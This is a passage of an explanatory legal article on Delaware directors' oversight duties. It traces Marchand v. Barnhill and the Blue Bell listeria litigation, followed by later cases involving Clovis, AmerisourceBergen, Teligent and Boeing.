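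Blue Bell had an outside auditor, Silliker, but Strine's list of things that defeat a claim refers to the board's use of auditors. As far as the minutes show, the directors heard about Silliker's work only in a passing remark from Bridges.

### "Mission critical" and "central compliance risks"

People remember *Marchand* for the phrase "mission critical", which appears once in the 37-page opinion. Near the end, Strine wrote, "In Blue Bell's case, food safety was essential and mission critical." That sentence describes one risk at one company. In the sentence before it, he gave the general rule that a board must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system of monitoring and reporting about "the corporation's central compliance risks".

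He varied the wording elsewhere. When he summed up the six facts, he wrote of "a compliance issue intrinsically critical to the company's business operation". In the closing paragraph, he called food safety "the obviously most central consumer safety and legal compliance issue facing the company". All these versions contain the word "compliance", which is missing from the phrase "mission critical".

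Lawyers soon used the shorter phrase, "mission critical", as a category. Jones Day's client note *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (August 2019) has it in the title, although the passage it quotes as the court's holding is the one about a compliance issue. The difference matters because many things are critical to a company's mission without being matters of legal compliance, such as whether customers will like next year's product or whether a key engineer will leave. If "mission critical" is the test, directors might have to monitor all of these or risk a charge of disloyalty. A test of "central compliance risks" would apply only where there is some law the company has to comply with.

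The narrower reading fits the opinion better. Strine stated a rule about compliance risks and then applied it to Blue Bell, where food safety was heavily regulated and also vital to the business. On this reading, he used "mission critical" to explain why the compliance risk was central. The broader reading also has some support, because early in the opinion he described a duty to monitor a company's "operational viability, legal compliance, and financial performance", which covers far more than obeying the law. He did not have to choose between the two readings, because food safety at Blue Bell met the test under either one.

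The opinion also leaves open who decides which risks are central. Directors have wide discretion over the design of a monitoring system, but Strine did not defer to them on what it should cover. He decided from the complaint that food safety was central, because he saw Blue Bell as a single-product company that could thrive only if customers trusted its product to be safe. He did not say whether the rule applies only to companies with one line of business, or how to rank the risks of a company with several. A company that sells groceries, fills prescriptions and runs a fleet of trucks, for example, has safety laws to obey in each business.

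Hindsight makes this worse, because a court hears the case after the disaster, when a risk that has just shut every plant is bound to look central. The requirement of bad faith gives directors some protection. If they honestly and plausibly believed that a risk was minor, failing to monitor it was a mistake, not a conscious failure. This is probably why the word "obviously" matters in Strine's closing paragraph, since it is harder to believe that directors innocently overlooked an obvious risk.

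*Marchand* also leaves unclear how much of a system is enough. Directors must try to set up a "reasonable" system, which sounds like a standard of quality, but Strine inferred that the board had made no effort at all, and he declined to examine effectiveness. Both sides could therefore quote *Marchand* in a dispute over a token system, such as one that gives the board a single page about safety each year. The directors would say that they had tried, citing General Motors. A shareholder would answer that nobody could think one page a year reasonable, so the effort was not in good faith.

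### How little would have defeated the claim

Blue Bell's board met every month. It could have told Bridges to bring a written summary of inspection findings and listeria tests to every third meeting, and recorded its discussion in the minutes. Under the reasoning of the General Motors case, that would probably have defeated the claim that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, even if the summaries lacked detail. Strine's examples of a schedule were quarterly or twice a year, so these discussions might have taken only a few hours of the board's time annually.

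One criticism is that the duty is a formality. A board can protect itself by putting safety on its agenda, and a court that will not examine how well an oversight system worked cannot easily tell a serious system from one that exists for show. Companies with good lawyers will add the agenda item, but their products may be no safer as a result.

But a board that receives reports has to answer for what it does with them. If Blue Bell's directors had received quarterly summaries in 2014, they would have seen the repeated positive tests for listeria and could not have defended themselves by saying that nobody told them. If they had then done nothing, Marchand could have brought an ignored-warnings claim, which Slights found impossible to make out because the board knew nothing. A director who expects to answer for a report also has a reason to read it and ask questions.

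The reply is only partly convincing, because a court would also judge the directors' response by whether they acted in bad faith. The early positive tests had not identified the dangerous species. If Bridges had told the board about them and said that workers were cleaning more thoroughly, the directors might have accepted that in good faith, much as Duke Energy's directors accepted management's account of the ash ponds. They would probably have won the lawsuit, and the outbreak might have happened anyway.

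Who writes the reports also matters a great deal. Bridges ran the plants, so a summary from him would have been a report on his own work. Management can answer a request for "an update on food safety" by saying that the audit went well, but it would find it much harder to leave out bad results if the board asked for every inspection report and every positive test. *Marchand* does not require boards to ask for all of these, but a director who wanted to know about listeria would.

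### W.J. Rankin and the eighth vote

The Supreme Court also revived the claim against Kruse and Bridges as officers. That ruling depended on the directors' independence, not on reporting systems. Marchand needed to disqualify directors holding eight of the board's 15 votes. He conceded that Reimann, with five votes, and Patricia Ryan, with one, were independent, so he needed eight of the remaining nine.

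Slights accepted the plaintiff's challenge to the independence of seven directors. Four were Kruse himself and three of his relatives, including Bridges. Two others were men who had spent their careers at Blue Bell. The seventh was Dorothy MacInerney, who had written a history of the company and a biography of Kruse's father. Slights called her "a close call". He rejected the challenge to Paul Ehlert, a local insurance executive whose uncle had been a pallbearer at E.F. Kruse's funeral in 1951. He also rejected the challenge to Rankin, mainly because Rankin had voted against Kruse.

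The directors' lawyers added that Marchand had not shown who paid for the college building named after Rankin, or why it mattered to him. This did not persuade Strine, who thought Rankin's history with the Kruses suggested "very warm and thick personal ties" between them. Rankin therefore counted as the eighth vote, and Strine did not need to decide about Ehlert.

Marchand brought the oversight claim against directors who held ten of the 15 votes and could themselves be held liable, so the claim did not depend on Rankin's friendships.

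### The directors were not found liable

In *Marchand*, the court decided only that Marchand's allegations could support a claim, and sent the case back to the Court of Chancery. It did not hold any director liable for the deadly outbreak, though people sometimes cite the case as if it had. No director had testified at that stage. Strine wrote that Marchand had met his "onerous pleading burden" and was entitled to discovery "to prove out his claim".

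That was still much more than most oversight plaintiffs get. Two days after the ruling, Sullivan & Cromwell told its clients in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* (2019) that the burden was high but a plaintiff could meet it. Jones Day expected plaintiffs' lawyers to rely on *Marchand* in new oversight suits, especially against companies that had suffered serious safety failures. Discovery would have let Marchand question the directors under oath about what they knew and why they had not asked for more. The parties settled before a trial could decide whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

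## What Blue Bell, its directors and its chief executive paid

Marchand's suit went to trial in February 2026 instead of settling, more than six years after the Supreme Court sent it back to the Court of Chancery. It was the first oversight claim to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). Jack Marchand died in 2022, and his estate took over as plaintiff. As of August 2026 the trial judge, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook, had not ruled on whether the directors acted in bad faith, so none of them yet owed anything on the claim. Blue Bell and Paul Kruse had already paid in other cases over the outbreak.

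### The $60 million settlement in Wenske

*Wenske*, a suit that investors in the operating partnership filed two months after Marchand's, did settle, for $60 million in 2020. The partnership, Blue Bell Creameries L.P., runs the ice-cream business. The holding company in which Marchand owned stock owns more than 69% of the partnership, and the *Wenske* plaintiffs were among the other partners. They sued the general partner, the holding company and all the directors Marchand had accused.

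The day after the Supreme Court revived Marchand's claim, the holding company's lawyers asked for a conference about the evidence the two suits shared and the possibility of combining them. The *Wenske* plaintiffs argued that Marchand could recover only what the holding company might have to pay because of their own suit. Slights, who was hearing both cases, thought this was a reason to try *Wenske* first.

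The *Wenske* parties accepted a mediator's proposal in December 2019, and Slights approved the settlement on July 13, 2020. Cook (2025) wrote in *Memorandum Opinion* that the holding company paid $15 million in cash, cancelled $45 million in debt, and received no money itself. Cook mentions no changes to how the board oversees food safety. Montgomery (2020) reported in *$60M Blue Bell Listeria Settlement Gets Chancery Court Nod* that the lawyers' share was $9 million.

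This was an odd result for Marchand, who was suing to recover money for the holding company. The holding company had just paid the settlement in *Wenske*, a suit over the same alleged failures. The directors were defendants in that suit too, but the money came from the company, and so indirectly from its shareholders.

### The board's committee sides with the shareholder

In August 2019, seven weeks after the Supreme Court's decision, Blue Bell's board handed control of Marchand's suit to a special litigation committee. Such a committee consists of independent directors who investigate a derivative claim and decide whether the company should pursue it, settle it or try to have it dismissed. One of the three members, Charles Elson, is a retired law professor from the University of Delaware.

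Shareholders often distrust these committees because the board being sued chooses their members. Blue Bell's committee investigated for four years. It concluded that the shareholder's claims should proceed, according to CSKD, the law firm that represents Marchand's estate. In September 2023 Cook, who had inherited the case when Slights retired, granted the committee's request to make the company the plaintiff.

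The committee then tried to settle with the directors through a mediator. When that failed, it asked the court to let the estate resume running the case, while keeping its own authority to act for Blue Bell. The directors objected to the wording. Cook replied in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Granting the Special Litigation Committee’s Motion* (2024) that it was not the defendants' place to limit the powers of a committee that was now their opponent.

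The committee's members could look at far more than the few board minutes on which Marchand had based his complaint, and they still thought the case worth pursuing. Frank Favia, a partner at the law firm Mayer Brown, told Bloomberg Law that this strengthened the plaintiff's position. The committee's conclusion does not prove bad faith, however.

### An attempt to end the case with the Wenske settlement

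In early 2025 the directors argued for the first time that the *Wenske* settlement had also ended Marchand's case, nearly five years earlier. The settlement released outbreak-related claims that "any" limited partner could have brought in *Wenske*. The holding company is a limited partner, so on this reading it had given up its claims against its own directors.

Cook thought the wording gave the directors a compelling argument. But they essentially conceded that nobody understood the settlement this way when they signed it. Cook wrote that it was "frankly hard not to find this line of argument discomfiting," and on December 10, 2025 he refused to dismiss the case.

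He had several reasons. When the parties negotiated the *Wenske* settlement, only the special litigation committee had the power to settle Marchand's suit, and it took no part in the talks. A derivative settlement also needs the court's approval, and nobody had told Slights that approving this one might end a second case. Cook doubted that Slights would have found such a deal fair to the holding company. It would have given up $60 million in cash and cancelled debt, as well as its own claims, to escape only a claim that was "difficult to plead and prove". Finally, a party can lose a right by staying silent about it for too long, and the directors had let Marchand's case continue for more than five years without mentioning the settlement.

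### The trial

The trial opened on February 24, 2026 and ended in late March. Some testimony went well beyond what Marchand had been able to allege in 2017. Andy Kollman, Blue Bell's quality control manager during the outbreak, testified that the company had found possible listeria in its ice cream in 2011. According to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026), Kollman said the chief executive at the time stopped further testing and distributed the products for sale. Kruse was chief executive in 2011. The earliest positive tests in the FDA's count came two years later, and none of them came from the ice cream itself.

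Kollman had started testing finished products for pathogens because the US Army, an important customer, kept complaining about high coliform counts. Slights had pointed out in 2018 that the shareholder's complaint did not connect coliforms to listeria, and Blue Bell still maintained at a hearing reported in August 2026 that there was no connection. Cook asked why, in that case, the company had responded to coliforms by testing for pathogens. He called this "extraordinary tension in the evidence", according to KWHI's *Judge Challenges Blue Bell’s Defense in Shareholder Lawsuit* (2026).

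All this is more dangerous for Kruse than for the outside directors, because if he stopped the tests, he knew about the risk, and they may not have. The estate's lawyers argued that managers had too much freedom to decide what the board heard, which is close to the reasoning in Strine's opinion. Current and former Blue Bell officials testified that the board met more often than most and that important food-safety information was available. At a trial, unlike in 2019, such testimony can make up for gaps in the minutes. But "available" could mean only that a director who asked would have got an answer, and Strine wanted a system that did not depend on somebody thinking to ask.

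Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), published just after the trial, called a win for the directors highly probable because bad faith is so hard to prove, although the court had reacted skeptically to their testimony about the reporting system.

The estate puts the damage to Blue Bell at $346 million, about half of its 2014 sales, and the directors and officers could be personally liable for it. Companies normally buy insurance for their directors and officers (D&O coverage), and insurers often fund the settlement of an oversight suit. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) reports that Blue Bell's directors had no such coverage for the trial. This is probably part of why the case reached trial, since the mediator had no insurer's money to work with. Without insurance, a large judgment might also be hard to collect from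 ten individuals.

### The company's guilty plea

Under a plea deal in May 2020, the operating partnership admitted to two federal misdemeanors for shipping adulterated ice cream, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Blue Bell Creameries Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $19.35 Million*. Under federal food law, a product is "adulterated" if it is contaminated or was made in unsanitary conditions.

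According to the plea agreement, after Texas found listeria in two Blue Bell products in February 2015, the company had its delivery drivers take the remaining stock off store shelves without recalling the products or telling customers why. Two weeks after the first report, Texas told the company about listeria in a third product, and Blue Bell again sent out no formal notice. The first public recall came on March 13, after federal tests had linked the ice cream to the patients in Kansas, so no public recall had taken place when the board's minutes of February 25 mentioned a "recent recall".

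Later in 2020 Judge Robert Pitman sentenced Blue Bell to pay $17.25 million in fines and forfeiture, in line with the plea agreement. The penalty was the largest ever to follow a conviction in a food-safety case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Blue Bell Creameries Ordered To Pay $17.25 Million In Criminal Penalties*.

Blue Bell paid another $2.1 million to settle civil claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from suppliers that cheat it. Military bases and other federal facilities had bought the ice cream. The government alleged that Blue Bell had made it in insanitary conditions. It also alleged that employees had removed products from federal buyers' freezers without properly telling officials about the possible contamination, although the contracts required a recall procedure. The company did not admit liability on these claims beyond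 what was in its guilty plea.

### The prosecution of Paul Kruse

Prosecutors first charged Kruse in May 2020, on the day they announced the company's plea. A grand jury indicted him that October for wire fraud and conspiracy, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Former Blue Bell Creameries President Charged*. Wire fraud means using electronic communications, such as emails or phone calls, in a scheme to get money or property by deception.

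The charges concerned an alleged cover-up rather than conditions in the plants. Prosecutors alleged that Kruse had employees remove possibly contaminated ice cream from stores without telling retailers or consumers the real reason, and that employees were supposed to cite an unspecified problem with a manufacturing machine if customers asked.

Kruse went on trial in Austin in August 2022 on five counts of wire fraud and one of conspiracy, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The judge declared a mistrial after the jury deliberated for four days and said it was "hopelessly deadlocked", according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order* (2022). Ten of the twelve jurors had voted to acquit, DairyReporter reported in *Trial of former Blue Bell Creameries CEO Paul Kruse ends* (2022).

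Prosecutors planned to try Kruse again in April 2023. In March they agreed to drop the fraud charges if he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and paid $100,000 (Insurance Journal, 2023). Kruse admitted that contaminated ice cream had shipped between January 1 and March 13, 2015, and gave up his right to appeal. He also agreed not to request records about the investigation under the Freedom of Information Act (DairyReporter, *Ex-Blue Bell boss Paul Kruse strikes plea deal*, 2023). A federal judge accepted the plea on March 28 (Weld, *Former Blue Bell CEO Fined $100K In Listeria Case*, 2023).

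The fine was small for the people involved. In one year before the outbreak, Marchand received more than four times as much in dividends on his 29 shares.

### What each side had to prove, and where the money went

| Case | What the plaintiff or prosecutor had to show | Who paid | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wenske*, settled in 2020 | The general partner broke the partnership agreement; reaching the directors required piercing the separation between the companies | The holding company: $15 million in cash and $45 million in cancelled debt | Other parties to the settlement and their lawyers |
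| *Marchand*, undecided as of August 2026 | The directors failed in bad faith to oversee food safety, and this harmed the company | The directors and officers, if they lose | The holding company |
| Prosecution of Blue Bell, 2020 | The company distributed adulterated ice cream | The operating partnership: $17.25 million, plus $2.1 million in the civil case | The federal government |
| Fraud trial of Kruse, 2022 | Kruse took part in a scheme to deceive customers, and meant to | Nobody | Nobody |
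| Misdemeanor case against Kruse, 2023 | Kruse caused adulterated ice cream to ship | Kruse: $100,000 | The federal government |

The misdemeanor was by far the easiest of these to prove. The Texas Lawbook explains that it requires no proof that the defendant intended to ship a tainted product or knew about it. A company can commit this crime even if its board has an excellent monitoring system. So the guilty pleas do little to help the estate, which has to show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty.

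The fraud charges required more proof than the shareholder's claim does. Prosecutors had to convince all twelve jurors beyond a reasonable doubt that Kruse had intended to deceive customers. The estate has to convince one judge that its account is more likely true than not. It doesn't have to show that anyone lied, because a director who never asked about food safety may have acted in bad faith without deceiving anyone.

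For the same reason, the ten jurors' votes to acquit Kruse are weak evidence about the oversight claim. The jurors heard a case about what he told customers in early 2015, while the oversight claim is mostly about how the board informed itself in the years before. The estate must also connect the board's failure to Blue Bell's losses, which prosecutors did not have to do. At the pleading stage, Strine required only a plausible link.

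Blue Bell's owners have borne most of the payments so far. The holding company funded *Wenske*, and through its 69% stake it in effect also paid about $13 million of the $19.35 million that the partnership paid the government. A fine on the company may make future managers more careful, but the money comes from shareholders who had no say in how the plants were run. Marchand's suit is the only one of these cases that could make the directors pay the company back.

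## Clovis, AmerisourceBergen and Teligent: drug companies and regulatory compliance

The directors of Clovis Oncology, a company developing cancer drugs, reviewed detailed information about its most important drug at every board meeting and spent hours discussing it, whereas Blue Bell's board apparently heard almost nothing about food safety. Shareholders still sued Clovis's directors for failed oversight, and *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Slights, 2019) allowed the claim to proceed on October 1, 2019, three and a half months after *Marchand*. In *Marchand*, Strine had called food safety "mission critical" to explain why a board needed some system for hearing about it. Slights, whose dismissal of *Marchand* Strine had overturned, used the same phrase to explain which warnings a board should notice once it has a system.

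### How Clovis counted shrinking tumors

In early 2014 Clovis had no drugs on sale and depended entirely on investors' money. The most promising of its three experimental drugs was rociletinib, or Roci, a lung-cancer treatment for a market worth an estimated $3 billion a year. Clovis was racing AstraZeneca, which was developing a rival drug, Tagrisso, for FDA approval.

Before a drug trial begins, the company and the FDA agree on a protocol, which sets out how the company will run the trial, analyze the data and measure success. According to the complaint, the FDA will not approve a drug if the company departs from the protocol. Clovis's protocol used RECIST, the most widely used standard for judging how solid tumors respond to treatment. The key measure was the objective response rate, the percentage of patients whose tumors shrink by a meaningful amount.

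Under RECIST, as the shareholders described it, a response counts only if a later scan confirms that the tumor has shrunk, so a rate that includes unconfirmed responses can be much higher than the final one. At a medical conference in May 2014, Clovis presented a rate of about 60%. According to the company's later settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the confirmed rate was 40%.

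The directors saw slides and reports that hinted at the problem, while the public kept hearing the higher numbers:

| Date | What management showed the board | What Clovis told the public |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | 58%, which would improve "as patients get to their second and third scans" | 58%, on calls with investors and in an August press release |
| About September 2014 | Roci at 63%, including unconfirmed responses, against a confirmed 70% for Tagrisso; another slide marked "*Unconfirmed" | The two drugs had similar response rates; in November, 67% for Roci |
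| December 2014 | The rate would be below 60% by mid-March, and perhaps below 50% | The annual report in February 2015, which every director signed, repeated the earlier figures |
| April 2015 | Between 37.1% and 53.3%, depending on the group of patients | 59%, in a medical journal the next day |
| October 2015 | 46% for Roci, labeled "(Unconf + Conf)", beside a "Confirmed" rate for Tagrisso | 60%, in early November |

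On July 7, 2015, management received final trial data showing a rate of 42%. A week later Clovis sold more than $316 million of new shares using a prospectus that gave the rate as 60%. All the directors signed it. Slights does not say they had seen the 42% figure, but in April they had seen data in which no group of patients had a rate above 53.3%. If those groups covered everyone in the trial, the overall rate could not have been 60%.

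The FDA asked for more data that autumn and insisted on confirmed responses. On November 16 Clovis announced that the confirmed rate was as low as 28–34%, and its shares fell 70%. Clovis gave up on Roci in May 2016.

### Why reading the reports did not protect the directors

The claim that the board had no oversight system failed. The shareholders admitted that a board committee was responsible for overseeing compliance with FDA rules and that the whole board regularly reviewed the trial, so Slights found it hard to see how they could prove the claim.

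The same facts supported the claim that the board had ignored warnings. Older cases had established that red flags count only if someone puts them directly in front of the directors or a "careful observer" would see them. After *Marchand*, Slights wrote, such an observer keeps watching the company's "mission critical regulatory issues". A reasonable director should therefore have noticed the word "Unconfirmed" beside the response rate of the company's most important drug, especially on a board with a Harvard oncologist and several veteran biotech investors.

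Slights also wrote that where outside regulation governs a company's "mission critical" operations, its board's oversight "must be more rigorously exercised". The next month, Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2019) presented this sentence as the court's reading of *Marchand* in *In re Clovis*, an article on the website of the firm that defended most of the directors. Slights went further than Strine, who described a minimum that every board must meet and did not say that the duty grows stricter as the risk becomes more important.

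Slights also used "mission critical" more loosely, applying it in one opinion to Clovis's operations, its regulatory issues, its drug, and its failure to follow the protocol. But he distinguished business risk, the chance that a lawful plan turns out badly, from the risk of breaking "positive law", meaning binding statutes and regulations. Depending heavily on a drug that might fail is a business risk, but miscounting the drug's results for the regulator is a compliance problem, and he expected the board to be vigilant about compliance.

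RECIST is a professional standard, not a statute, and Clovis could have chosen a different protocol. It became a legal matter because Clovis adopted it for an FDA-regulated trial. The risk was central because the company's future depended largely on Roci, which needed FDA approval. Patients' safety mattered less to the ruling, although the board had also seen reports that Roci caused severe QT prolongation, a disturbance of the heart's electrical rhythm, in some patients.

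The directors replied that the FDA's requirements were unclear. They said that interim results did not need confirmation on Roci's accelerated approval track. According to a board report from October 2015, the company would cite the unconfirmed 46% in the FDA's review, which might mean that the agency had no objection. If the directors honestly believed this, they were not acting in bad faith. Slights could not settle the dispute at the pleading stage, but he noted that the complaint gave a different account, in which management had given the FDA a figure of 50% in June without saying that it included unconfirmed responses.

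He found enough facts to infer that the directors "did understand (or should have understood)" that the company was misreporting the rate. The words "should have understood" are hard to reconcile with the bad-faith requirement, because they describe carelessness and the shareholders needed to show that the directors knew. The ruling probably does not depend on those words, since the comparison slides make knowledge a fair inference at this stage. But the wording shows how easily demanding closer attention from directors can lower the standard of fault.

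The directors had a better argument about harm. Slights conceded in a footnote that Roci may not have worked, in which case nothing the board did would have saved it. This is a strong answer to a claim for the drug's lost value, but a weaker one to a claim for the $20 million penalty Clovis paid the SEC or the $142 million in cash and shares it paid to settle a securities suit, because those payments resulted from what the company had told investors.

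### A small pharmacy in a very large company

AmerisourceBergen, now called Cencora, distributed a range of drugs throughout the United States. The trouble was at a pharmacy in Alabama that only filled syringes with cancer drugs. The pharmacy belonged to an oncology distributor, which belonged to the company's specialty group. *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou*, the law firm Potter Anderson's summary of Vice Chancellor Glasscock's August 2020 ruling, sets out the allegations.

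Drug makers put slightly more in a vial than the dose on the label. This "overfill" is not meant for patients. The pharmacy allegedly pooled it from many vials and used it to fill extra syringes, so it could sell more doses than it had bought. Technicians who filled more syringes from overfill earned bigger bonuses. The shareholders also alleged that the pharmacy worked in unclean conditions, skipped required sterility tests, and filled syringes without valid prescriptions. It had not registered with the FDA as a manufacturer or repackager.

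AmerisourceBergen closed the pharmacy in 2014. The specialty group pleaded guilty in 2017. *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou (AmerisourceBergen)*, a page by the shareholders' lawyers at BLB&G, lists a criminal fine of $208 million and a forfeiture of $52 million.

Glasscock thought it likely that the board had no effective reporting system for this part of the business. According to the complaint, the board had not devoted any part of a meeting to drug safety in the years the syringe program ran, and the company had left the pharmacy out of its compliance program. But Glasscock concentrated on the warnings:

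- In 2007 an independent report identified gaps in compliance.
- In 2010 the specialty group's former chief operating officer filed a whistleblower suit on the government's behalf, alleging multiple violations.
- The Justice Department later sent the specialty group a subpoena.

The 2007 report is the weakest of the three. Glasscock accepted the allegation that the board's audit committee never received it, and directors cannot consciously ignore a document they haven't seen. Their failure to follow up on it suggests poor monitoring more than bad faith. The other two are much stronger because AmerisourceBergen disclosed both the suit and the subpoena in its annual reports. Directors signed the reports that mentioned the suit, so they could hardly claim they hadn't been told about it.

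Glasscock reasoned that such a small unit still counted because AmerisourceBergen worked in a highly regulated industry, under rules that protect health and safety, so its board had to exercise its oversight rigorously. This shifts the focus from the importance of the product to that of the legal duty. The syringe program was not critical to AmerisourceBergen in the ordinary sense, since the company closed the pharmacy and carried on. But handling drugs safely and legally was basic to everything it sold, and cancer patients faced the danger whatever the pharmacy's share of sales. If only a unit's size mattered, a company could put its most dangerous work in a small subsidiary and its directors would not have to ask about it.

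Glasscock's reliance on the warnings partly answers the objection that no board can follow every regulated unit of a large group. Directors who learn from a lawsuit and a subpoena that one unit may be breaking the law can ask questions about that unit without watching all the others as closely.

Shareholders' lawyers welcomed the decision. Miller (2020) told investors in *Delaware Court Says Board Must Properly Monitor Mission Critical Compliance Risk* that it should encourage those who want to hold boards liable for poor oversight of "mission critical" operations at highly regulated companies.

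### What a fuller record did to the AmerisourceBergen case

After the ruling, the board appointed a special litigation committee, which gave the directors their best defense. The committee ended up with one member, Dennis Nally, who investigated and concluded that most of the directors had not breached their duties and that continuing the suit would harm the company. Blue Bell's board had also appointed a special litigation committee, but that committee sided with the shareholder.

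In November 2023, Glasscock (2023) granted Nally's request to dismiss *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou*. Because the members of such a committee have to judge their fellow directors, a court examines the committee's independence, the scope of its investigation and the reasons for its conclusions, rather than simply deferring to it. The shareholders argued that a committee of one was inherently suspect. Glasscock agreed that its only member had to be "above reproach", but found their objections to Nally unpersuasive.

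The company looks very different in the 420 exhibits to Nally's report than it does in the complaint. The audit committee had been expressly responsible for legal and regulatory compliance since 2004. It met about ten times a year, and at about half of those meetings compliance, legal or audit officials reported on incidents and what management was doing about them. Its chair also reviewed reports from an anonymous hotline. In 2007 the company hired a senior official to review compliance at the specialty group and the company's pharmacies, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the syringe pharmacy stayed outside the compliance program the whole time.

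A company can have hotlines, audits and committees and still miss misconduct in one unit. But the directors were liable only if they knew they were failing in their duty, and a board that hears about compliance several times a year has a good argument that it was trying. Justice Traynor affirmed the dismissal for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Cencora, Inc* (2024), "with little comment", according to Montgomery's *Del. Justices Uphold Toss Of AmerisourceBergen Syringe Suit* (2024).

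### What Teligent's board was told

The case of Teligent, a New Jersey company that made generic creams and injectable drugs, resembles Blue Bell's more closely. On September 2, 2025, Chancellor McCormick, the chief judge of the Court of Chancery, decided which claims against Teligent's former directors and officers could continue (*Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, McCormick 2025).

FDA inspectors found five potential violations at Teligent's main laboratory in 2016, six in 2017, ten in 2019 and 15 in 2021. In September 2019 the agency rated the facility's compliance unacceptable, which meant it could refuse to approve new products made there. Two months later it sent a warning letter calling Teligent's drugs "adulterated". Before the 2019 inspection, the chief executive, Jason Grenfell-Gardner, had emailed a manager about closing off part of a plant so that inspectors would not see it in use.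 "We don't have enough lipstick for that pig," the manager wrote. Teligent filed for bankruptcy in October 2021, six weeks after the last inspection report.

Teligent's board had no committee for FDA compliance, and the minutes of its audit committee's 30 meetings between 2017 and 2021 never mention the subject. The directors met less than a week after the first inspection in 2016. Grenfell-Gardner had suggested a slide about the inspection, but the chief scientific officer, Stephen Richardson, opposed it. "We need to be aligned on what we say," he wrote. Neither the meeting's slides nor its minutes mention the inspection.

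The first discussion of an inspection in the minutes is from November 2017, more than a year later. Grenfell-Gardner told the directors about that year's findings and said he did not expect them to affect future approvals. According to the complaint, the board also learned of the 2019 inspection report and warning letter.

### Why Teligent's result was the reverse of Clovis's

McCormick let the no-system claim against the directors proceed. She compared the complaint with *Marchand* point by point and called the alleged failures "about as close to an utter failure as it gets". The compliance risk was central because Teligent could not make or sell its drugs without the FDA's approval. It had several products, but all of them depended on meeting the same legal duty.

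The directors' best answer was that they had known about the inspections and the FDA's letters, so they could not have "utterly failed" to oversee compliance. McCormick replied that their knowledge showed only that managers could inform the board when they chose to. The company had also hired three consultants to help fix the problems, but the complaint did not suggest that the board had hired or supervised them. The distinction comes from *Marchand*, where Strine included the board's own use of outside consultants in his list of things that defeat a claim.

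McCormick also went beyond Strine, who had said that the court was not judging how well a reporting system worked. She wrote that a court deciding whether directors made a good-faith effort must look past the mere existence of a system to "some indicia of effectiveness." This would help a shareholder challenge a committee that exists only on paper. It also revives Slights's worry in 2018 about judging controls after they have failed.

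The ignored-warnings claim in Teligent failed because the directors' information came through managers who could make bad news sound harmless. McCormick asked, "Did the flag look red?" By contrast, the Clovis board had seen the relevant numbers, and the warnings at AmerisourceBergen came from outside and appeared in the company's own public filings. Teligent's filings for 2017 and 2018 said that its facility complied with FDA manufacturing rules, which McCormick took as a further sign that the directors did not understand how serious the problems were.

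This is convincing for 2017 but less so for the 2019 warning letter. Directors need little expertise to be alarmed when they learn that the FDA considers their company's products adulterated, even if the chief executive reassures them. McCormick pointed out that the complaint identified no detailed board reports, but she did not separately discuss how the directors should have understood the letter.

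The combination of the two claims still works better than the reasoning that protected Blue Bell's directors in 2018. Teligent's directors escaped one claim because they had not understood the warnings, but the other claim was based on their having no system for finding out.

The complaint was also easier to sustain because Teligent itself was the plaintiff. A bankruptcy administrator had taken control of the company, which was suing its former leaders directly and so did not have to show that demand was futile. It also had management's emails, which shareholders rarely get. But it did not have the directors' own communications, so it was no better placed than a shareholder to prove what the directors had known.

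### Why the finance chief left the case

Officers have oversight duties too, but mainly within their own areas. McCormick let the claim against Grenfell-Gardner and Richardson continue, because they apparently knew about the FDA's warnings and did not pass them on properly. She dismissed the claims against Damian Finio, the chief financial officer.

FDA compliance is not usually a finance chief's job, and the complaint accused Finio of hiding the cost of Validant, one of the consultants, not of hiding the FDA's findings. The board had expected to pay about $1 million and perhaps another $1 million later, but Teligent had spent an estimated $3.3 million. It then paid $445,000 to settle a dispute over unpaid invoices. McCormick could not see how the board's ignorance of these costs had caused harm. The complaint also did not allege that the bills would have alerted the directors to the compliance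 failures.

In April 2018, Finio's predecessor had also suggested to him that Teligent adopt a broader charter for its audit committee, and Finio did nothing about it. This looks like the more serious lapse, but McCormick did not discuss it when she dismissed the case against him. She also dismissed a claim that the officers had been grossly negligent, holding that an oversight claim against an officer requires bad faith, just as it does against a director. On this view, it doesn't matter in oversight cases that a company's charter protects officers less than directors.

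### A warning about the phrase

Bloomberg Government's *Bankrupt Teligent Wins Round Against Board That Oversaw Collapse* (2025) described the suit as one about "mission-critical compliance risks", merging two expressions Strine had used. In a footnote, McCormick accepted Slights's reading of *Marchand* as fair but cautioned against confusing the "mission critical" rhetoric with the rule about central compliance risks. She wrote that every mission-critical risk may be a central compliance risk, but some central compliance risks may not be mission critical. AmerisourceBergen's syringes fit that description because the company could do without the pharmacy, but its directors still had to respond to signs that it was breaking the law.

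## Boeing in 2021 and 2026: the same risk and two results

Boeing's business depends on airplane safety, and federal regulators police it closely, so the company's directors had to oversee it on any reading of *Marchand*. Shareholders have sued them twice for failing to do so. The first suit followed two crashes that killed 346 people, and Zurn let it proceed in September 2021. On August 13, 2026, she dismissed the second, which followed a panel blowing out of a plane in flight. By then safety came up at every board meeting, and the shareholders based their case on the reports the directors had received.

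### Two crashes and no safety committee

The crashes in 2018 and 2019 involved the 737 MAX and a fault in its software design. Shareholders alleged that Boeing had rushed the plane through approval and tried to limit the expensive training pilots would need to fly it. By 2020 Boeing estimated the total cost of the crashes, including the grounding of the fleet, at $22.5 billion.

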